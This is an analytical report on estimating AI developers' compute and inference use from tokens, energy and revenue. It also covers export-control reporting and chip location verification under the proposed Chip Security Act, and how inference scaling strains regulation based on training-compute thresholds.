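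The $69.8 billion due within 12 months of September 30 is more useful. It is about 1.8 times annualised third-quarter spending, and Anthropic can add to it by signing more contracts. Each dollar could also buy more chips if Anthropic replaces short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, as it plans to. Part of the long-term capacity is to come from a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases compute from partners that provide and manage the data centres.

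OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. If it grows three- to fourfold, OpenAI would have between 5.2 million and 7.0 million H100e by the end of the year. If OpenAI pays prices like the one Google agreed to pay SpaceX, its total would be near the bottom of that range or below it.

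SpaceXAI's compute is harder to track than it was in 2025, when the company could use all the compute at the Colossus sites. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e there, but it had rented out Colossus 1, leaving at most about 1.1 million for its own developers. From October, Google rents another 280,000, and the start-up Reflection AI rents a smaller amount. SpaceX keeps adding chips at Colossus 2, so its own developers may still gain compute each quarter.

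## Tokens, energy and prices: estimating inference from use

Electricity and cloud bills show how many chips a developer has available, but not how much work those chips do for users. Outsiders can also estimate inference from how much text models process, the energy each request takes or the money customers pay.

### From tokens to chips

In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. To process one, a model multiplies and adds once for each active parameter, which makes two operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. For $N$ active parameters and $T$ tokens,

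$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times N \times T$$

$$\text{chips} \approx \frac{\text{operations per second}}{\text{rated speed of one chip} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip actually achieves, averaged over busy and idle hours.

Suppose a company processes a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) tokens in a 30-day month on a model with 100 billion active parameters. That takes about $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ per second. 39,000 H100s could do this work at their full 8-bit speed, but the company would need 390,000 at 10% utilisation.

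| Assumptions | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, 10% utilisation | 390,000 |
| 30 billion active parameters | 117,000 |
| 300 billion active parameters | 1,170,000 |
| 30% utilisation | 130,000 |
| 5% utilisation | 780,000 |
| 30 billion and 30% | 39,000 |
| 300 billion and 5% | 2,340,000 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 60 for the same number of tokens. Most leading developers publish neither the size of their models nor their utilisation, so a token count alone is little help in estimating how many chips they use.

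A utilisation of around 10% is plausible. In the earlier example of 100 people using Kimi K2.6 on one rack, the chips did about 150 milliseconds of arithmetic in a job that took about a second, which is 15%. At the speeds reached in Epoch AI's test runs, the same job would take just over three seconds, and utilisation would fall to about 5%. Serving more people at once raises utilisation, because each read from memory then produces a token for more of them. But operators need enough chips for the busiest part of the day, so utilisation drops in quiet hours.

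The formula also leaves out the compute used to compare each token with those before it. This is minor for a short question but can become a large part of the total when an agent works through a long document or codebase.

### Reading, writing and reuse

Tokens also differ in how much chip time they take. Writing a token takes more than reading one, as the Kimi K2.6 example showed. If a new prompt begins with text the model has just read, the operator can skip most of the work by reusing the stored results, which is called caching.

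Prices give a rough idea of how the costs of reading, writing and reusing tokens differ. According to ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's price list from August 25, a million tokens on GPT-5.5 cost $5 to read, $30 to write and $0.50 to reuse from the cache. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were cheaper, but their prices had the same ratios. Prices include profit, so the underlying costs may have different ratios.

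*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average request late in 2025 had about 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, based on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Output was therefore 6% of the tokens, but it would be 29% of the bill at OpenAI's price ratios. If 80% of the input came from the cache, the bill would fall by about half with no change in the token count.

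Caching matters most for agents, because an agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at every step. For example, an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of code and adds 1,000 at each new step sends 590,000 input tokens over 20 steps, but only 39,000 are new. A company that counts every input token would report about 15 times as many as one that counts only new tokens.

### What companies publish

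Google publishes the broadest count. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces", up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month would take about 1.25 million H100s, more than a third of the chips Google had running at the end of 2025. But much of Google's traffic probably goes to models with far fewer than 100 billion active parameters, which would need fewer chips.

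Google also reports traffic through its APIs, the connections that let other companies' software use its models. In October 2025 the rate was 7 billion tokens a minute, which Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) defined as customers' direct use of Google's own models. The rate was about 19 billion in May 2026, and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put it at 22 billion in July. The newest figure, from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), is nearly 32 billion, which is 4.6 times the rate of a year earlier if the definition hasn't changed.

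OpenAI reports only its API traffic, which excludes ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute on March 31, when it announced a $122 billion funding round. Google's rate was similar that quarter, at 16 billion.

CRN's *Microsoft Q4 2025* reports that Microsoft's Foundry service, which sells access to models from OpenAI and others, processed over 500 trillion tokens through its APIs in the 12 months to June 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said this figure looked "narrowly" at Foundry and was up more than sevenfold, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Tunguz's *281b from one customer* quotes Microsoft as saying in January 2026 that over 250 customers were on track to process more than a trillion tokens each that year. That implies a minimum of only 250 trillion tokens, half the total for the year to June 2025, so it can't be used to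 measure growth.

| Date | What the company counted | Tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google, all products | 480 trillion |
| Year to June 2025 | Microsoft, Foundry APIs | 42 trillion on average |
| October 2025 | Google, direct API use by customers | 302 trillion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, APIs | 648 trillion |
| May 2026 | Google, all products | 3,200 trillion |
| May 2026 | Google, APIs | 821 trillion |
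| October 2026 | Google, APIs | 1,380 trillion |

The monthly figures for APIs assume that the companies' rates per minute are averages. If they are peaks, the monthly totals are lower.

China's National Data Administration said that the country was using more than 30 trillion tokens a day at the end of June 2025, or about 900 trillion a month. By that December, ByteDance reported more than 50 trillion a day for its Doubao models alone. Either use grew very quickly in those six months or the two counts cover different things.

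OpenRouter's data cover far fewer tokens than the big companies' totals, but they include the model used for each request. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed over 100 trillion tokens from about two years of traffic, an amount Google was processing in a day by May 2026. Models with downloadable weights handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Chinese models in this group averaged 13% of tokens over the year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens to more than half.

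Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a representative view of how people use language models. That is doubtful for market shares, because the platform attracts developers who like to switch between models, while many large companies buy directly from one supplier. Its figures on request length are probably more useful, though they too come more from developers' software than from ordinary chatbot users.

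### Why the totals can't be added

Adding these figures would count some tokens two or three times. A request that goes through OpenRouter to a Google model can appear in OpenRouter's count, Google's API count and Google's total. Other tokens would be missing, including everything people type into ChatGPT.

The companies also don't fully explain what they count. OpenRouter's count of output tokens includes the hidden reasoning that some models generate before the answer. Google doesn't say how it counts reasoning, cached input, images or video. Two models can also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

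In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world average was about 100,000 tokens per person a month, according to The American Bazaar (2026). For 8.3 billion people, that is 830 trillion tokens a month, about a quarter of what Google alone had reported two weeks earlier. Altman may have been speaking loosely or thinking only of chatbots and APIs. Google's total also includes the AI summaries in its search results, which had over 2.5 billion monthly users and appear without anyone asking a chatbot.

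Trends within one company's token count are more reliable, but they don't directly measure growth in compute. Google's total rose almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026. Its inference compute could have grown much less if the extra tokens came from caches or small models.

### Energy per prompt

Energy offers a way around the unknown size of the model. If outsiders know how much electricity an average prompt takes, they can multiply by the number of prompts:

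$$\text{average power} = \frac{\text{prompts per day} \times \text{watt-hours per prompt}}{24\ \text{hours}}$$

In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, based on measurements in its own data centres. A 10-watt light bulb uses about that much in a minute and a half. The figure included the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, idle reserve machines, and cooling. Counting only the AI chips while they were working, Google got 0.10 watt-hours. Two careful studies could therefore differ by more than a factor of two just because they counted different uses of energy.

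Altman had given a similar number two months earlier, 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining how OpenAI had calculated it. That summer, OpenAI also said people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Multiplying the two gives 850 megawatt-hours a day, or an average of 35 megawatts.

OpenAI had 600 megawatts of capacity at the start of 2025 and 1,900 at the end. ChatGPT's prompts account for only about 6% of even the lower figure. Research and training took roughly half of OpenAI's compute, so most of the half used for inference is still unaccounted for.

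Some of the missing power went to serving API customers and generating images and video, and some chips were idle or running below full power. Long tasks may account for much more of the gap. Google's figure is a median, so it would hardly change if a small share of prompts used a thousand times as much energy, but total energy use would rise greatly.

The earlier worked case can be used to estimate how much energy long tasks take. At 1,450 watts per installed chip, its 390,000 H100s draw about 565 megawatts, which works out to 0.41 watt-hours per thousand tokens. An average OpenRouter request, with 6,400 tokens, would then take 2.6 watt-hours, or 11 times as much as Google's median prompt. The 20-step agent would take about 240 watt-hours, as much as a thousand median prompts, if the model reprocessed its whole input at each step, and about 16 watt-hours with perfect caching. These figures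 are illustrations, not measurements, but they show why the number of prompts is a poor measure of use once people give whole tasks to agents.

Energy figures also go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the year before its 2025 measurement. Pichai reported that daily requests in the Gemini app had grown more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, but he gave neither the number of requests nor a new energy figure. Applying the 2025 measurement to 2026 traffic would mean assuming that the energy saved by better chips had offset the extra energy used by longer answers.

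### From revenue to chips

Revenue can also lead to a number of chips. A company's gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. If those costs are mostly compute, then

$$\text{H100e for inference} \approx \frac{\text{annual revenue} \times (1 - \text{gross margin})}{\text{price per H100e-hour} \times 8{,}760}$$

OpenAI is the best developer to test this on because its revenue and compute are both known for the same date. Its annualised revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. The table uses two plausible rental prices and the range of margins that Epoch AI considered for Anthropic.

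| Gross margin | Cost of serving customers | H100e at $1.50 an hour | H100e at $2.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4 billion | 304,000 | 228,000 |
| 60% | $8 billion | 609,000 | 457,000 |
| 40% | $12 billion | 913,000 | 685,000 |

The supply-side estimate, based on electricity, was 1.74 million H100e in total. If half of those were used for inference, that would be 870,000, or between 625,000 and 1.1 million given the uncertainty in the total. The two ranges overlap only if OpenAI's margin is near the bottom of the assumed range. At a margin of 60%, the revenue method gives only about half to two-thirds of the expected number of chips.

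Free users are the most likely explanation. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026 but just over 50 million subscribers. Serving free users brings in little revenue but still requires chips, and a company may record the cost as marketing, which doesn't reduce its gross margin.

OpenAI's spending supports this explanation. It spent about $8.3 billion on inference compute in 2025. If its annualised revenue grew steadily from $6 billion to $20 billion during the year, it took in about $12 billion, so inference cost about 70% of revenue. Applying that share to the year-end revenue rate gives 800,000 to 1.07 million H100e, which is close to the supply-side figure. But the match is partly circular, because Epoch AI used the same spending reports to check its estimate of the fleet. Without those reports, the error ranges of the revenue and supply-side estimates overlap mainly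 because they are so wide.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, an annual rate of $40 billion. If inference still cost 70% of revenue and chip prices hadn't changed, OpenAI would have needed about twice as many chips for inference as at the end of 2025. But its total compute was on course to more than triple over the year. Some of the difference is because the revenue figure doesn't include growth in the fourth quarter. The rest could be because research was taking a larger share of compute, free use had grown, or inference cost more relative to revenue.

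Revenue is also a useful check on token counts. In March, OpenAI's API was processing about 648 trillion tokens a month, and the company's revenue from all products was $2 billion a month. Business customers provided a little over 40% of that revenue, or about $0.8 billion. If all of this had come from the API, customers would have paid about $1.23 per million tokens. At GPT-5.4's August list price, an average OpenRouter request costs $3.28 per million tokens, or $1.59 if 80% of the input is cached.

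OpenAI's customers must therefore have used many cheaper models, reused even more of their input or received large discounts. All three make it harder to estimate the number of chips from token counts. They also cast doubt on the price of about $5 per million tokens that Tunguz assumes for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. At that price, OpenAI's own API would have brought in $3.2 billion a month, more than the whole company earned.

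### Use that nobody counts

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without reporting anything to its developer. Google said in July 2026 that people had downloaded its small Gemma models over 900 million times, including more than 300 million downloads of the Gemma 4 models released in April. Downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated system may download the same model every time it starts, and a single copy on a company's servers can answer millions of requests.

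Use on phones and laptops is probably still small by comparison. If every one of those 900 million downloads produced 1,000 tokens a day, the total would be 27 trillion a month, less than 1% of Google's own volume in May. This use needs no data-centre chips, so it wouldn't appear in the chip counts either.

Larger open models matter more, because they run on the same chips as commercial services. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models were losing share on OpenRouter, but warned that their total use could still be growing, since people most often host these models themselves. When a company runs Kimi K2.6 on rented servers, its tokens are also missing from every published total, even though the chips appear in the sales data. Chip supply at least limits this uncounted use to the roughly 10 million working H100e that the five leading American developers weren't using at the end of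 2025.

Developers' use of their own models is also mostly hidden. According to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), one person at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month. Under the worked case's assumptions, that usage would keep 39 H100s busy around the clock. A thousand such employees would need 39,000 H100s, about 2% of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Internal use can grow very fast. Google's AI tools for its own developers processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day in May. Under the same assumptions, three trillion a day would take about 35,000 H100s, under 3% of the number needed for Google's published total. Few other developers have released a comparable figure. A model that a company keeps for its own staff has no customers, price list or public API, so the revenue method and API token counts both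 miss it.

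## Inspection, location checks and reporting rules

Outsiders must estimate most of these quantities because companies don't have to report them. Governments do collect some records of AI chips, mainly through export controls, and several proposals would add more.

### What companies already have to report

An exporter applying for a US licence has to state the buyer, the destination and the number of chips. These records are incomplete because for years sales to most countries other than China needed no licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, can also send officials abroad to check that goods are where the buyer said they would be, but it has had little money for this. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for all its export enforcement.

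Rented chips left even fewer records. In 2009 BIS decided that export rules didn't cover renting out computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud company in Malaysia could therefore serve Chinese customers without applying for a licence. Under the rule of November 19, 2026, exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100e. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count together and that centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

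The licence applications could give BIS its first official list of large Chinese rentals. The rented clusters that journalists have described are far above the limit, so the list could cover most of the rented compute. But the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and it doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States. US law also generally keeps licence applications confidential, so the public might see only totals, if anything.

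The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used for training and the model's energy consumption, but not the compute they use for inference. A separate EU energy law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their electricity use and other figures every year. That is enough power for about 245 B300s, so the law covers sites far too small to find by satellite. However, the reports don't separate AI chips from ordinary servers, and the EU publishes totals instead of figures for each site.

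In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies report every quarter if they had, or planned to acquire, a cluster capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit. If BIS had counted 8-bit operations, the rule would have covered even the 50-megawatt sites in the earlier example, which have about 62,000 H100e each. The proposal never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

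BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued that same month, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which would have produced records of many more sales. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

Other American measures involve little disclosure about compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to disclose how many chips they run. The White House said six companies have agreed, under a voluntary accord from September 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. An auditor might look at compute, but neither commitment includes publishing a chip count.

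### Five ways to check a location

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen studied how regulators could check where exported chips are. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Feldgoise about the results. The study compared five kinds of check:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site
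- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends in hardware
- video inspections
- inventory management tools, which are software for keeping track of an owner's chips
- geolocation, which can use satellite navigation, the networks a chip connects to, or the travel time of signals

CSET judged each method on four criteria, which are roughly whether an outsider can confirm the result (verifiability), whether the location is precise enough to use (accuracy), whether the result is hard to falsify (security), and whether the regulator can run the check again later (repeatability). Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

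Signal timing works because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. If the round trip takes time $t$ and light travels at speed $c$, the chip can't be further away than

$$d = \frac{c \times t}{2}.$$

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in two milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to travel there and back, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. If the signal travels through optical fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, the limit is about 200 kilometres. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip must be outside China.

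A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip. The method can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one, so it depends on trusted servers close to the chips. It also needs more precision near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, and a two-millisecond reply to a server there wouldn't rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough in Hanoi, but 20 miles corresponds to a delay of only about 0.2 milliseconds at the speed of light.

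The think tank IAPS had proposed timing checks two years earlier, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It accepted that they were less precise than satellite navigation but considered them the most promising option, because a regulator needs only a rough location that the owner can prove.

### Why timing costs less than inspection

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, signal timing was expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections.

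The main reason is probably that the cost of inspections rises with every site, while one timing system can check all the chips. If exporters had sent 200,000 chips to 400 sites and 10,000 were missing, visiting 40 random sites at $25,000 each would cost $1 million and find about 1,000 of the missing chips. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even if it detected only one missing chip in ten, it would find as many as the inspections at no greater cost.

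Inspectors with good tips would do better than random visits, and a timing system would produce false alarms that somebody has to investigate. CSET's result suggests that such differences don't change the ranking of the two methods across the conditions it simulated. But all the scenarios share the same basic model, so a mistake in it would affect them all. The simulation also can't show how much smuggling either method would prevent, which Feldgoise calls unknowable.

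Feldgoise says the timing method has serious limitations, and CSET's *Export Controls* concludes that the most effective approach would probably add a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors could go to the places where the timing system had failed to confirm that chips were present, instead of choosing sites at random.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time (Political Wire (2026), *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval needed to attach them, and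 lawmakers expected to release the defence package within days (Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act had not become law as of December 5.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad within a year of enactment (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). It would also cover chips that are re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. This added coverage matters because American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but don't make them in the United States.

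The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists periodic site inspections and signal timing among the options, but also companies' own statements. Faisal's summary of the bill also mentions inventory monitoring, one of the methods that failed CSET's test. The law could therefore produce good evidence of where chips are or very little, depending on which mechanism Commerce chooses, and it might not choose until late 2027.

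Supporters mainly argue that BIS needs to know where to look. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that BIS "has no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he said timing checks would locate chips only at the country level, but that even this would separate chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those worth investigating.

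The industry's objection that tracking may not be feasible has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. On November 30, the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia presented this as a way to combat smuggling. Nvidia also plans physical checks at customers' sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

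Cost doesn't look like a serious obstacle either. A timing system that cost $1 million and covered 100,000 chips would add $10 per chip, and Nvidia's newest chips sell for around $40,000.

Security is a harder problem. Some critics compare the bill with the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in government access. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that data-centre operators already monitor each GPU's power use and temperature, which reveals more than checking whether a chip is within a 50-mile radius. It adds that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

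The critics' concern has some basis, however. IAPS suggested that regulators might one day combine location data with the ability to lock or slow down chips remotely. A system that only measures signal delays can't lock or slow chips, but foreign buyers may worry that Washington will ask for more later. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that the bill could reduce trust in American chips abroad, and Beijing has denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains. Huawei produces far less than Nvidia, so buyers have few alternatives for now, and any loss of trust would probably affect sales mainly in later years.

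### What location data would add to the estimates

Location checks could replace the weakest number in the smuggling estimates, the detection rate, which researchers currently have to guess. Suppose checks on a million exported chips confirm that 940,000 are in a permitted country. At most 60,000 are then in the wrong place, since some of the unconfirmed chips will be broken, in storage or switched off. If inspectors trace a random sample of 500 unconfirmed chips and can't account for 100, about 12,000 of the 60,000 are probably missing, give or take 2,000. The true margin of error would be larger because chips usually go missing in batches, but the range would still be far narrower than in current estimates, where the high end is more than five times the low end.

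This calculation works only for chips in the system, and most of the chips already smuggled into China are unlikely to be included. Nvidia's tool covered about 100,000 GPUs in late November, roughly a tenth of the chips Nvidia sold in one quarter of 2025. The company did not say when the new requirement would start.

Location checks also work only if the chip is switched on. The H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong and a pallet of servers waiting for power in Malaysia couldn't respond to a signal. Inspectors can count these chips, but a visit shows only what is at one site on one day. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed left the equivalent of about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. A timing system could have verified any that were running at a permitted site Nvidia hadn't visited.

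If companies keep the data unless they see a problem, as supporters propose in response to privacy concerns, nobody outside those companies will have a total. A public count of confirmed and unconfirmed chips in each country would improve the estimates much more, without revealing the address of any data centre. CNAS has also proposed that companies notify BIS each time they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip, which wouldn't require any new technology. BIS could then follow chips through the resellers that now fall into the "Other" category, although a dishonest reseller could file a false notice.

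None of this shows who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chips that Alibaba reportedly rented from Megaspeed in Southeast Asia would have passed a location check. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, but an occasional check is enough to find out which country a chip is in.

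### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of the work as three separate things to verify. Cloud companies know who their customers are because they bill them. In January 2024 the US government proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It hadn't finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later.

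Nvidia now asks for some of this information itself. According to The Information, it won't allocate chips to neoclouds until they list their customers and the capacity each one needs (Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia may soon know more about who rents AI chips than any government does. But the lists only show what customers plan to use, and Nvidia has no duty to publish them.

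Cloud companies have good reasons to keep customer information confidential. Rivals who know a developer's computing capacity can infer how large a model it could train and how much demand it expects.

Publishing only totals would partly address this objection. If providers reported the total compute they rent to Chinese companies, researchers could replace ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e with a nearly exact count, at least for the providers that reported.

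A cloud company's reported total hides each customer's share only if the company has enough customers. If it reports that it rents 300,000 H100e to AI developers and has only two such customers, each can subtract its own share and learn how much the other rents. This is a problem in AI because one developer can fill an entire campus. Statistical agencies handle this by withholding figures that cover too few companies. A regulator could protect customers by combining several providers' figures, publishing them a year late, or collecting the details in confidence and publishing only a national total.

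Technology might eventually reduce how much companies have to disclose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), based on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, discusses chips that could help verify reports of how much compute a job used while keeping other details private. It also lists possible attacks and open research questions for each mechanism, so regulators can't yet rely on these mechanisms as they could on a bill or an inspection.

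Even a perfectly verified compute total wouldn't show how much went to inference. Developers would have to report that share themselves. Unless regulators first decided how to count overlapping uses, two companies doing the same work could report very different numbers.

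## What chip and inference data can warn of

Estimates of AI chip holdings and inference compute could give early warning that AI is becoming more capable, or that a capability is spreading from its first developers to more companies, countries and groups, which researchers call diffusion. Both can happen without a record training run, so a database of training runs could miss them.

### More capability from the same model

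Once a model exists, its developer can let it work longer on each task. OpenAI demonstrated the effect in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, whose score on a mathematics test rose as OpenAI spent more compute on each question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much training compute. He offers a rule of thumb, which can be written as

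$$\text{effective training compute} \approx \text{actual training compute} \times (\text{increase in inference})^{0.7}$$

Under this rule, a 100-fold increase in inference has the same effect as a 25-fold increase in training compute. The benefit is largest for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and for tasks that take people a long time.

The developer can also run more copies of the model. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100e, each H100e produces 1,000 tokens a second, and one agent needs 50 tokens a second:

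$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{50} = 2{,}000{,}000\ \text{agents}$$

The 1,000 tokens a second is only a round number. Epoch AI's inference model, which is fitted to test results, gives better values. Epoch AI used it to estimate how fast all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 (about 8.6 million H100e) could run Kimi K2.6. The last three rows of the table are those totals divided by the number of H100e.

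| Case | Output tokens per second per H100e | Agents on 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Round number | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, 8,000-token prompts | 2,300 | 4,700,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, 25,000-token prompts | 700 | 1,400,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000-token prompts | 58 | 120,000 |

Epoch AI considers 25,000 tokens typical for coding agents, so 1.4 million is probably the most useful of these figures. It could be too low because the estimate leaves out the compute saved when an agent reuses text it has already read. It is too high for the best closed models if they are larger than Kimi K2.6, as Epoch AI suspects.

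Artificial Analysis's tests with real coding sessions, described earlier, give a similar range. GB300s totaling 100,000 H100e would run about 2.3 million agents, at 57.5 per chip. The same compute in H200s would run only 140,000, at 1.4 per chip. The test speeds may differ from 50 tokens a second, but the type of chip matters as much as the H100e total.

A developer can also choose to run fewer agents faster. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, considered a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, running on specialised chips that match 100,000 H100s in arithmetic performance. He calculated that the chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second.

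OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than ten times this much compute at the end of 2025, so either could have assigned hundreds of thousands of agents to AI research without buying more chips. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of their coding-agent use at API prices was recently doubling about every month. This growth doesn't measure how much agents speed up their research.

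Agents doing AI research also need chips for their experiments. Dean expected a leading developer in late 2027 to spend 6% of its compute on running research agents and 35% on experiments, because extra agents would be little use without chips to test their ideas. He called this a best guess, but if he is roughly right, a developer's total compute is a better guide to its research capacity than the number of agents it runs.

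Inference can also improve the next model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. Before each move, a search procedure ran the model thousands of times and usually found a better move than the model's first guess. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the search's choices and repeated the process with the improved model. After 40 days and 4.9 million games, the model could play without search at about the level of a human professional. Ord doesn't know whether the same process would take language models as far. If it did, a company could make its internal models much stronger while outsiders saw only that its chips were busy.

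### The dispute over training thresholds

Some laws use training compute to determine which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. California's law on frontier AI uses $10^{26}$, as did the American executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025.

Ord argues that inference scaling threatens to break this approach. If users of a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, use 10,000 times as much inference on each task, then by his rule of thumb it would perform like a model trained with about $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, above both thresholds. They could do this for a few important tasks and run everything else normally. By Ord's rough figures, a GPT-4-level model is trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The 100,000 H100e in the earlier illustration could generate that many tokens about a single problem in 28 hours.

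Ord accepts that many techniques for using extra inference eventually stop helping, so a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he notes that developers were raising these limits quickly, and that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

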